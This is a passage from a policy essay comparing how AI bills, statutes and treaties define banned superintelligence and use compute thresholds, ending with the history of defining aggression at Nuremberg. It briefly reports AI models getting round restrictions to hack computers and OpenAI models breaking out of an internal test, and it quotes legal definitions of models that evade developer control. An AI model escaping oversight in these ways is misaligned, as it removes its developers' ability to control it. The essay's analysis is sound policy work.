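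Reason, which opposes the bill, argues that it would outlaw AI that the leading companies already use. The sponsors' own press release supports this argument. In the text reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, they wrote that AI models can already get round restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that is right, existing models show at least two of the forbidden characteristics. Someone who favours starting broad could accept this result and wait for the law to be narrowed. Casar, however, told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of medical breakthroughs, so he may not have meant to ban as much as the bill's wording does. The bill would also create a department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the sponsors expect some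 current models to remain in use once altered.

This ambiguity is serious because individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Reason, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness generally means knowingly taking a serious risk, and an executive who had read the sponsors' press release could hardly deny knowing that the company's models might have a forbidden characteristic. But a court probably would not imprison anyone based on the words "could lead to".

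The temporary pause is much easier to apply because it depends on training compute. Stan reports that it would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reports that they would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment.

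This mechanism can narrow a broad ban, but an administrative event ends the pause. If the Senate refused to confirm the department's leaders, the pause could continue even after researchers had found a reliable way to tell safe models from dangerous ones. It could also end before anyone had learned much, if the department filled its posts quickly and wrote weak rules.

Congress had not passed the Act by the November 2026 elections. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said he wanted a "skinny bill" in the new Congress, aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design and build better ones. He thought it might attract some Republicans. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the existing Act, but Reason found that the Act uses the term "recursive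 self-improvement" only once and never defines it. A ban on recursive self-improvement alone would need that definition, while a ban on everything that could lead to superintelligence would not, so Casar would have to define the term earlier if he chose the narrower and more popular bill.

### A British ban with life imprisonment

The campaign group ControlAI drafted the British bill. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with helping to write it. Sobel presented the bill to Parliament on 8 September.

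ControlAI's own draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not depend on whether the system is cleverer than people. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes almost identical words from the bill that Sobel introduced. Under this definition alone, Ball's mathematician would be legal as long as it couldn't overpower the state. But the draft separately makes it an offence to pursue automated AI research, which Ball's system was also supposed to do.

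The draft also extends the ban to activities that might lead to superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to specify four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology, all without meaningful human direction. Work designed to produce a "material improvement" in any of these skills would count as work designed to facilitate superintelligence.

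Suppose a security company in Manchester trains a model to break into its clients' networks unaided, so that the clients can repair the weaknesses. On a literal reading, its engineers would be committing an offence that carries up to life imprisonment, and the draft expressly rules out an intention to produce benefits as a defence. The company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. An engineer who merely disregarded the risk could also be guilty, and the court would presume a substantial risk if the work had materially improved one of the skills.

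An improvement would be material if a relevant expert would consider it a "meaningful increase". The Home Secretary could publish tests and thresholds, but courts would treat the results as evidence, not as conclusive proof. The draft therefore leaves most of the definition until after the ban is law, and the reasoning behind the required precautions must be reviewed at least every six months. However, the draft makes the ban easier to widen than to narrow, because the Home Secretary could add precursor skills but has no stated power to remove the original four. A developer who followed every required precaution could still be convicted. Protecting the Manchester company would probably require Parliament to amend the Act.

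The draft's broad language is easier to defend when it applies to orders to stop. The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction on a reasonable belief that a precursor skill had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to national security, even if nobody had broken the law. The direction would last up to six months and could be renewed after the Home Secretary reviewed the evidence and gave Parliament reasons. If the fear proved groundless, the company would have lost some months of work. The draft relies on the same loosely defined skills for life sentences, where a mistake would be much worse.

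The bill has little chance of becoming law, since private members' bills rarely pass without government support. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support this one, although they were considering narrower measures against national security risks. Sobel and the campaign group ControlAI have also not kept to a single definition of superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, about an amendment Sobel promoted before the bill, describes superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". That wording seems to require all three abilities, including an effect on other countries that the later bill does not mention.

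### Agreeing on red lines before drawing them

The Global Call for AI Red Lines took the same approach in diplomacy. Its organisers first sought agreement that there should be prohibitions, and left governments to negotiate the wording by the end of 2026.

Some of the organisers' separate examples would need much less definition than others. A ban on AI that helps develop weapons of mass destruction would have to define how much help is too much. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons does not depend on how capable the system is, because it restricts what governments do with it. Governments could agree to such a ban and enforce it within their own armed forces without knowing where dangerous capability begins, but it would not cover a company training a model that might escape.

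A year after the call, a general agreement still looked remote. Roll Call reports that President Trump, speaking at the United Nations in September 2026, repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The Sanders and Casar bill would order American officials to pursue an international ban, and ControlAI's draft would require the British government to convene or co-convene at least one international ministerial meeting every six months. Sobel was looking to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. These are plans to start a negotiation that the call's organisers had hoped would be finished by December. The call's vague wording helped them collect impressive signatures, but it did not get governments to define the lines it left out.

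### Making the developer prove safety

Tegmark thinks legislators can avoid having to define superintelligence by putting the burden of proof on developers. If credible experts thought a system could cause harm, its developer would have to show a regulator, which he calls an "FDA for AI", that it would not. The developer might have to show that the system wouldn't teach terrorists to make biological weapons and that people could keep it under control. The regulator would reject the system until the company could make a convincing case.

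His main example is thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He points out that banning only medicines that cause missing limbs would have been a poor response, because the next drug might damage the kidneys. It is better to make companies measure all of a drug's effects and let independent experts compare the harms with the benefits.

Tegmark gets the history of thalidomide wrong, and the correct history supports his argument better. He says that the drug injured more than 100,000 American babies. The usual estimate is about 10,000 worldwide, and very few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve it. She thought the manufacturer's evidence of safety was inadequate, and she later became concerned about reports of nerve damage in adults, but she did not know that the drug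 caused birth defects. The law required the company to show that the drug was safe, so she could block it without identifying its worst danger and without a statute that named that danger.

Licensing also simplifies the criminal law. Prosecutors don't have to prove that an unapproved drug is dangerous, because selling it without approval is already an offence. An AI statute could likewise make it an offence to release a model without a licence. Whether a developer did so is a clear question of fact, and the licensing body would make the harder judgment about danger. A company that misjudged what "dangerous" meant could be refused a licence and barred from selling its model, but nobody would go to prison for that mistake.

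The law must still specify who needs a licence. Ball gave the example of Lumina, a company that sells genetically engineered bacteria for people to brush onto their teeth. He said it didn't have to consult the FDA because the statute treats the bacteria as probiotics. Lumina was not legally making a drug, so it didn't bear the burden of proof that drug makers do. Tegmark's trigger, a system that plausible experts think could cause harm, has the same problem, but worse. Some expert could plausibly say that about almost any advanced model, and a developer can't know in advance whom the regulator will believe.

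The law must also say what the developer has to show. Ball objected that safety regulators don't generally ask companies to prove a negative. American aviation officials, for example, ask a manufacturer for statements about a plane's parts, such as the composition of the turbine blades, and compare them with technical standards. They don't ask for proof that the plane will never crash. Ball doubted that anyone could write equivalent statements for a system that can be used for almost anything. Tegmark replied that a government could set the overall target, such as the average number of flight hours between failures, and let companies decide how to meet it.

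Tegmark gave nuclear power as an example, saying that a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building a reactor. But that rule defines both which event the company must avoid and how probable it may be. The number is also a political choice. If 400 reactors each ran exactly at the limit, there would be one meltdown somewhere every 25 years on average, and some voters would think that too many. For AI, legislators would have to decide what counts as loss of control and how much risk of it they would accept, so the definition that Tegmark had removed from the ban would be needed again as the standard for granting a licence.

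It may be hard to prove that a model meets even a simple pass mark. Suppose the regulator required a developer to show that a model gives working instructions for a biological weapon in fewer than one in a million attempts to obtain them. About three million attempts without a failure would support that claim at the usual 95% confidence level, because a model with a failure rate of one in a million would have only about a 5% chance of getting through them all. A developer could automate that many attempts, but it would be much harder to show that they resembled those of a skilled attacker, who would not choose questions at random. And no company can repeatedly release a superintelligence to test whether it takes over.

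Tegmark might welcome this result for superintelligence. He says most scientists who work on the problem agree that nobody yet knows how to control something so much more intelligent than people. If that is true, no developer could meet any sensible standard, and the regulator could refuse every application without fixing an exact pass mark. The standard matters much more for systems like Ball's mathematician, which might be safe and would certainly be useful. Their developers could fairly complain if the regulator kept refusing licences without telling them what evidence would be enough.

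Reversing the burden of proof lets the state act before it knows exactly which capabilities are dangerous, and gives companies a reason to find out. Inspectors would still need a way to decide which of the thousands of new models need a licence. For their pause, Sanders and Casar chose a threshold of 10^25 training operations, which does not measure danger directly.

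## The case for measurable stand-ins

Legislators can count operations, revenue or documents even if they cannot agree how much capability is too much. The laws that governments have passed for the most advanced models mostly put duties on any developer that passes a countable limit. They leave a regulator, or the developer itself, to work out later which capabilities are dangerous.

Supporters of this approach argue that a regulator first needs a short list of companies to question, and that a crude count of training compute can supply one. Few of them think that the size of a training run measures danger. The enacted laws rely mainly on three stand-ins for capability: training compute, company size and the company's own published safety framework.

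### Europe's rebuttable presumption

The EU AI Act comes closest to defining a capability in law. It places extra duties, including testing and incident reporting, on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The EU Artificial Intelligence Act website defines that as a risk specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities" that has a significant impact on the European market because of the models' reach or the harm they can foreseeably do. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a law firm's copy of one of the Act's explanatory recitals, describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

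The Act ranks models against each other without specifying, in either definition, what a dangerous model can do. The best model would therefore qualify as having high-impact capabilities even if every model in the world were harmless, and a weaker model might not qualify even if every model could help someone build a biological weapon.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a consolidated text current to 27 July 2026, sets out two ways for a model to qualify. Technical evaluation may show that it has high-impact capabilities, or the European Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Both routes take time and expertise, so the law also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

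When the Commission designates a model itself, it must consider a list of criteria. The list in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* starts with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of training compute. Later items include benchmark results and the number of business users. An official can count most of these, but the list does not assign them weights.

A developer can also contest the classification. The accounting firm EY (2025) explains that the developer files its arguments with its notification to the Commission, which decides whether the evidence supports them. Those arguments must concern what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). For example, a developer that used 3 × 10^25 operations on a training run that went badly could show that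 its model is much less capable than its rivals.

In Europe, then, training compute determines who has to produce evidence first, but the legal test is still capability. The Commission can apply the rules to a worrying model that took little computation to train, and a developer can get a mediocre model exempted even if it exceeds the compute threshold. The Commission must also amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, though in July 2026 it was still 10^25 floating-point operations.

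### Fixed lines in California and New York

California uses training compute to define a "frontier model." Senate Bill 53, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies the term to broadly trained, adaptable models whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. A developer can't exempt a model above that threshold by showing that it is weak, and the definition excludes dangerous models below it. The legislature acknowledged this second problem, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that California may then need more legislation.

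The law does define a harm. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
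- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere. It counts damage to intangible property, but the EU's definition of a serious incident seems not to.

Anthropic's draft federal bill would use these same figures to decide whether to block a model. In California, the definition mostly determines what developers must assess and write about. Whether the California law covers a company depends on compute and revenue, so nobody has to prove a catastrophic risk to show that it applies.

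New York now has almost the same law as California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original Responsible AI Safety and Education Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators would change it. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original article with one modelled on California's before any company had to comply.

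The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with the 15 days California usually allows. Officials will also be able to add detail to the Act, because *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that a new state office will have power to make rules. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* places that office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, once a year, for the legislature to consider.

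South Korea's AI Basic Act also starts from training compute. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU with nineteen countries that have no frontier developer and finds that only the EU and Korea combine a numerical trigger with a power to designate further models.

| Law | Whom it covers | Harm it names | Who fills in the detail | Penalty |
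|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities (presumption above 10^25 operations), and of models the Commission designates | Systemic risk, a relative term with no figure for deaths or damage | The Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Catastrophic risk: over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Large developers, in their own frameworks | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
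| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Catastrophic risk, as in California | Large developers, and a new office with rulemaking power | Civil fines, lower than legislators first proposed |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI businesses whose systems reach 10^26 operations, or that officials designate | Broad risks to health, rights, infrastructure and financial stability, but no named catastrophe | The government, by decree | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |

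For a company with revenue of €500 million, the maximum penalty in Europe is €15 million, about fifteen times California's maximum for one violation. The Korean maximum is roughly a month's salary for a senior AI researcher.

### Counting the company's money

California's $500 million test measures company size by the revenue that a frontier developer and its affiliates earned in the previous calendar year. It determines which developers must publish a safety framework. The 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper proposes basing the whole law on the company instead of the model.

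Company size is an attractive stand-in because accountants already measure it. Better training methods don't change it, and a company covered by the law can't avoid its duties by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones. Regulating the company also makes sense when the danger arises before release, as it did when OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test. In such cases, what matters is how the company secures its systems and supervises its staff, whichever model it is testing.

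Revenue, however, is a poor guide to who is building powerful AI. A supermarket chain may have far more than an AI developer, which is one reason California also requires a large training run. A new developer may have no revenue at all. Suppose a start-up raises $5 billion in January 2027, sells nothing, and by October has trained a model with 10^27 operations. It would be a frontier developer under California law, so it would have to report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about any model it released. But it would not be a large frontier developer, so it would not need a safety framework. Nor could the attorney general fine it under the Act for failing to report an incident, because the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers.

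A different measure of size would cover this start-up. Dean Ball's proposed statute would use annual spending on AI research, and New York's original Act used the cost of training. New York's legislators gave up that better measure when they copied California. But any measure of size will fail to cover a small company that finds a cheap way to build something dangerous.

### Thresholds that developers write for themselves

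California's law does address capability in the safety framework, which a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish. The framework must explain how the company defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards follow when a model reaches one, and how the company uses outside evaluators. It must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models. If the company violates its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million.

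California has therefore made capability thresholds binding but left companies to write them. This answers one of the strongest complaints about vague law, since a company can hardly claim it had no warning of a rule it wrote. The company also knows its models better than legislators do, and can revise its framework as its tests improve.

The arrangement perversely rewards companies for making vaguer promises, though. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model if novices who use it complete more than six of ten steps in making a pathogen. Another promises not to release a model that gives novices "significant" help, without defining the word. If both models get novices through seven steps, the attorney general can easily show that the first developer broke its promise, but would have a long argument over whether the second did. Karnofsky had already noticed that existing frameworks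 leave much room for interpretation, and penalties for breaking them give companies a reason to leave more.

A developer can also change its promise. California requires it to publish a materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. On a plain reading, a company could relax a threshold on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish its reasons three weeks later. It could not claim the old threshold still applied, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Criticism from customers, employees and politicians might deter a company from relaxing its threshold, but the statute sets no minimum standard for it.

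New York could do better if its new office used its rulemaking power to specify what a framework's thresholds must contain. Officials would then control the definition instead of the developer, subject to whatever limits courts place on delegating that power.

### What twenty jurisdictions have left undefined

Schwab and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that legislators rarely define capability first. They examined 101 laws, guidelines and strategies on general-purpose AI published by the end of July 2026. Fifteen of the twenty binding documents did not define general-purpose AI. Definitions were more common in the non-binding documents.

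This finding weakens the case for defining capabilities first less than it may seem to, because a law can define an offence without defining the technology used to commit it. A law against sexual deepfakes, for example, can define the forbidden image without mentioning general-purpose models.

Of the 127 prohibitions the study counted, 90 concerned what people do with AI, 24 concerned what a system can do, and 13 concerned harmful results. None specified a level of capability at which it took effect. About half of the prohibitions on uses were in binding law, compared with about a fifth of those on capabilities.

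Legislators seem to find it easier to forbid conduct than capabilities, and they have done so without waiting for an agreed measure of capability. Schwab and colleagues object that such laws can be enforced only after someone has misbehaved or been hurt, whereas officials can test for a capability before release. They also argue that countries can fill many gaps in their own laws, such as the lack of a duty to report incidents, before governments agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit.

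The study's sample excludes all military and national security law, as well as the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. The study also records only what legal texts require, not whether anyone obeys them. It can therefore show that binding duties exist without capability thresholds, but not that those duties work.

A stand-in can easily replace the capability it represents, even in the study's own vocabulary. The study calls a definition "capability-based" if it covers models that pass a numerical threshold, such as one for training compute or parameter count. Under that classification, a law could regulate by capability without anyone testing what a model can do.

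### A treaty that counts operations

The laws described so far mostly use compute to decide who must report. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods, wants to use compute to decide which AI systems to ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the institute's draft treaty, which a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce worldwide.

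The draft defines superintelligence as AI with "sufficiently superhuman cognitive performance" that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. On its own, this definition would be unworkable for the reason Hernandez gives, that an inspector could not safely wait for proof. The draft deals with this by requiring the parties to presume that a developer is trying to create superintelligence if it exceeds the treaty's limits without authorisation from the coalition's technical body. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that makes the institute's case, has a version called *Article II* that contains the same presumption.

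With the presumption, governments would not have to argue about a company's intentions, which is what makes a ban based on conspiracy law difficult. A company could not defend itself by saying it was only building a tool for mathematicians. It would have to ask permission beforehand, and the technical body could grant exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The European presumption allows a developer to present evidence against it afterwards, but the draft treaty does not mention such a right.

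Anyone could train a model using fewer than 10^22 operations without asking permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would have to report the run in advance, hand over its code and give supervised access to its data. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. Above 10^24, training would be illegal. A lower ceiling of 10^23 would apply to further training of models that existed before the treaty, because people have already downloaded many powerful ones and no government can get them back.

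Limits on hardware would support the limits on training. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at their rated speed. Someone who secretly ran them continuously would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Real training runs are less efficient, and at 40% of the rated speed, reaching 10^24 would take five years. Inspectors would have a fair chance of finding the chips in that time.

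Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what the finished system can do, but they call compute "an available proxy" because nobody can confidently predict a system's capabilities before training it. This is the best argument for using a stand-in in a law about training, since a capability test comes too late if creating the model is itself dangerous.

The idea predates the current bills. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, Miotti (2023) proposed a ban above 10^24 operations and regulation above 10^21. He called these thresholds "imperfect proxies," and his draft required governments to review the ban's threshold at least once a year.

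### One model under every threshold

One example shows how much these texts differ. Suppose a developer trains a model using 5 × 10^25 operations, which would take the 20,000 chips in the earlier cyberattack example about 72 days.

This training run would be illegal under either draft treaty, because it is 50 times the 10^24 limit. It would also be illegal under the pause that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar propose, because it is five times their limit of 10^25.

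The EU's presumption begins at the same number. The developer may still sell the model in Europe, but if it does, it must notify the Commission and meet the extra duties for systemic risk, unless it can show that the model's capabilities don't justify them.

In California and New York, the model is halfway to the threshold of 10^26 operations. It isn't a frontier model, so the developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for it or apply its safety framework to it, even if the company earns $50 billion a year. The model is also below the Korean threshold. If the developer later trains the model for another 6 × 10^25 operations, the total will be 1.1 × 10^26 and the Californian duties will begin.

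The bans start at 10^24 or 10^25 and the American reporting duties at 10^26, even though asking an innocent company for information does little harm. Everyone involved can do the same calculation, but they disagree about how dangerous a model of a given size might be and how much they would give up to avoid the danger. Scher and colleagues set their limit below the level at which they expect current methods to produce dangerous systems, to leave a margin for error. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

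A compute threshold is precise, but it reflects a judgment about acceptable risk that is easy to miss because the number looks technical. A developer cannot contest that judgment unless the law, like the EU's, lets it rebut the presumption.

### Better training and longer thinking

The main objection to compute thresholds is that computation is becoming a less reliable measure of capability. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A single invention can have a larger effect. In the same research, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, accounts for a 7.2-fold reduction.

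If the computing needed to train a model falls by two-thirds each year, a model that needed just over 10^26 operations when California passed its law in September 2025 would need about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and about 1.1 × 10^25 the year after that. By the end of 2027 it would fall below the European threshold too. That rate is an estimate of past progress, and nobody knows whether it will continue.

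Some capable models fell below the thresholds in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and describe both models as near the frontier at the time. Neither would have triggered the EU's presumption. In July 2026, Schwab and colleagues judged from outside estimates that France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere had still not trained a model above California's threshold.

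Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses when it runs. Reasoning models work through a question before they answer, and they often do better with more computation. Suppose someone runs one copy of a model for a minute to look for weaknesses in a company's network, then runs a thousand copies for a day. The second attempt uses 1.44 million times as much computation and is much more likely to succeed, but the model's training compute is the same. California counts the computation used for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that teaches many models to reason, but not the computation those models later use to reason.

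Scher and colleagues recognise both difficulties. They would ban research into better training methods as well as large training runs, because capping only one would let capability keep growing through the other. They also concede that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe when run, governments would have to control its use. Their compute limit therefore depends on a much more intrusive law, which has to specify forbidden research by something other than a count of operations.

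Updating the threshold may not solve the problem of efficiency, because the laws differ on whether it should rise or fall. Miotti expected governments to lower it, since dangerous systems will need less computation over time. But California tells its Department of Technology to recommend changes that keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models at the frontier, which favours a higher threshold as developers build larger models. A model that could help with a biological weapon in 2026 will be just as helpful in 2029, when it may be far behind the frontier and outside the law. The EU's comparison with the most advanced models also favours a higher threshold, although the Commission must take account of algorithmic improvements, which would justify a lower one.

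### Choosing whom to examine

Defenders of stand-ins can reply that a threshold doesn't have to measure capability if regulators use it only to decide whom to examine. A tax inspector may audit a restaurant because it reports unusually low takings. Low takings are not an offence, and many honest restaurants have them, but they are a reasonable place to start. If the books are in order, the audit takes up only an afternoon of the owner's time.

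This reply works well for the EU, where a developer can argue that it doesn't belong on the list and the Commission can add one whose model falls below the compute threshold. It is weaker for California, whose law provides no way to examine a model below 10^26 operations, however alarming its behaviour. California could therefore miss an efficient new model that is dangerous.

That defence doesn't work at all for the draft treaty or the Sanders and Casar pause, where exceeding the compute limit is itself the violation. Their supporters have a different and fairly good defence, which is that a developer can calculate its training compute in advance and so always knows whether it is about to break the law. No capability threshold gives such clear notice. Critics object that a compute ban forbids harmless models along with dangerous ones, which is a serious objection, but it is about the ban's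 breadth rather than its vagueness.

Once the regulator has its list of companies and their test results, it must also decide whether any model is too dangerous to release. The number of operations won't help with that decision. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on testing or verifying AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, and six of the provisions were in binding law. The great majority of the 136 named no threshold, benchmark or condition for failure. Only two called for tests of how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which is the comparison an inspector would need for biological weapons.

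A stand-in can give governments time to write that standard, provided somebody has the job of writing it. California requires a yearly review of its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". All three concern which companies the law covers. The review doesn't include the capabilities that make a model dangerous, and the Act requires only developers to define those.

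## How the crime of aggression was punished, defined and left unenforced

Roughly, a country's leaders commit the crime of aggression when they start an unlawful war. In 1946, judges at Nuremberg convicted German leaders of it under a law that did not define it. Governments did not agree on a definition for a permanent court until 2010, and by late 2026 that court had apparently still brought no case for aggression. AI laws are too new to show what happens over decades when punishment comes before a definition or when enforcement waits for one, but the history of aggression includes both.

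### A list of acts in 1933

After the First World War, the victors planned to try Kaiser Wilhelm II for "a supreme offence against international morality". According to *Prosecuting Aggression* (Weisbord, 2008), the Netherlands, where he had taken shelter, refused to hand him over to a court applying law made after the event. A draft treaty of 1923 and a protocol of 1924 called aggressive war an international crime, but neither came into force. The Nuremberg judges later recalled that governments had objected to the 1923 draft mainly because aggression was hard to define. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 did come into force, and its parties, including Germany, renounced war as an instrument of national policy. But the pact did not define aggression, set a penalty or create a court.

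Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, thought a definition of aggression would be "a trap for the innocent and a signpost for the guilty", because an honest government might fall within it by accident while a dishonest one would learn how to stay just outside it. The Soviet Union disagreed and proposed a definition at the Disarmament Conference in February 1933. Ferencz's *Defining International Aggression* reprints the debate that followed in March.

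That summer the Soviet Union and several of its neighbours signed the *Convention for the Definition of Aggression* (1933) in London. Lithuania signed a separate *Convention Defining Aggression* (1933) with Moscow. Under the main convention, the aggressor is the first state to do any of five things:

- declare war on another state;
- invade its territory;
- attack its territory, ships or aircraft;
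- blockade its coasts or ports;
- support armed bands that have invaded it, or refuse to cut off their help.

An observer could apply most of this list by checking where and when events happened. The parties also ruled out excuses for aggression in advance, and an annex gave examples, including strikes, revolutions, bad administration, economic boycotts and broken diplomatic relations.

In September 1939 the Soviet Union invaded Poland, claiming that the Polish state had ceased to exist, and in November it invaded Finland. Poland and Finland were both parties to the convention, and the annex had ruled out excuses like a neighbour's internal collapse. The convention's precise wording made the breach obvious but did not prevent it. The League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union over Finland, but the convention itself provided no court or penalty.

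### Jackson asks for a definition

In June 1945 lawyers from the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union met in London to write a charter for the trial of the Nazi leaders. According to *Negotiating the Crime of Aggression* (de Hoon, 2020), the American and British delegations thought it essential to define aggression, while the French and Soviet delegations opposed defining it.

Robert Jackson, a Supreme Court justice, led the American delegation and later the American prosecution. The minutes in his *Report of Robert H. Jackson* (1949) record that on 19 July General Nikitchenko, for the Soviet Union, argued that Allied declarations had already established that German policy was aggressive, so the tribunal only had to decide how guilty each man was. Jackson asked why, in that case, they needed a trial at all.

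Jackson worried that if the charter left aggression undefined, an American judge would hear evidence that Germany had been provoked, threatened or economically strangled. The British delegate, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, gave the example of Norway. Germany would say it had invaded only because Britain was about to act against Norwegian iron supplies, and the trial might turn into an inquiry into British plans. Jackson wanted a clause, like the one in the 1933 convention, saying that no political, military or other consideration could excuse going to war.

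The French delegate, Professor André Gros, answered that drafters who start defining things cannot easily stop. He said they would also have to define unlawful warfare and the laws of humanity, and would end up with 340 articles. He preferred to let the judges consult existing treaties. Nikitchenko added that the founders of the United Nations had just declined to define aggression, and he did not feel competent to do it himself. Jackson told them, "Either we or the court have got to define this concept."

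The delegates left the definition of aggression to the court. The American draft of 31 July still named the Kellogg–Briand Pact as a guide for the judges. On 2 August, according to minutes reprinted in *Defining International Aggression*, Nikitchenko asked to remove that reference too, and Jackson did not think the loss very serious. Article 6(a) of the final charter covers the "planning, preparation, initiation or waging of a war of aggression", or of a war that breaks treaties, and conspiracy to do either, but it doesn't explain what makes a war aggressive.

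The Soviet draft would in effect have made aggression a crime only when the Nazis committed it, and Jackson would rather have let the conference fail than accept that. In a note of 31 July, included in *Defining International Aggression*, he refused to charge German officials with acts that would not be crimes if American officials committed them. The delegates eventually described the crime in general terms but gave the tribunal power to try only people who had acted for the European Axis countries.

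### The verdicts at Nuremberg

When Jackson opened the prosecution in November 1945, he admitted that the lack of a definition was perhaps a weakness. He offered the judges the 1933 list instead, leaving out naval blockades. Neither the tribunal nor the later courts at Nuremberg stated concretely what an aggressive war was.

The defence lawyers argued that the charge was retroactive. When the defendants acted, no statute had defined aggressive war, no law had fixed a penalty for it and no court existed to try it. The tribunal replied that the charter expressed existing law. It reasoned that Germany had renounced war in 1928, so a war of national policy was illegal, and the men who planned and waged one were committing a crime. As a comparison, the judges cited the Hague Convention of 1907, which banned certain methods of warfare without calling breaches criminal, though courts had punished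 soldiers for such breaches for years. The judges also treated the rule against retroactive punishment as a principle of justice, and saw no injustice in punishing a man who attacks his neighbours in defiance of treaties, because he must know that he is doing wrong.

This reasoning is weakest where it moves from illegal to criminal. A company that breaks a contract acts unlawfully, but its directors don't go to prison for it. Bassiouni (2017), in *The History of Aggression in International Law*, concluded that the 1928 pact had not criminalised anything and that the charge violated the legality principle, although he had worked to make aggression a crime. Weisbord reports that many scholars, perhaps most, doubt that the interwar agreements did more than expose a state to claims for compensation. The argument from knowledge is better, because a minister who orders an invasion doesn't need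 a definition to know that it is wrong, though he may not expect to be personally punished for it.

Weisbord counts twelve men convicted at Nuremberg of crimes against peace, the charter's term for aggression. De Hoon names only eight, those also convicted of conspiracy. Rudolf Hess, once Hitler's deputy, was the only one of the twelve not also convicted of war crimes or crimes against humanity, and he received a life sentence. Every man sentenced to death had been convicted of war crimes or crimes against humanity, so no one was hanged for aggression alone.

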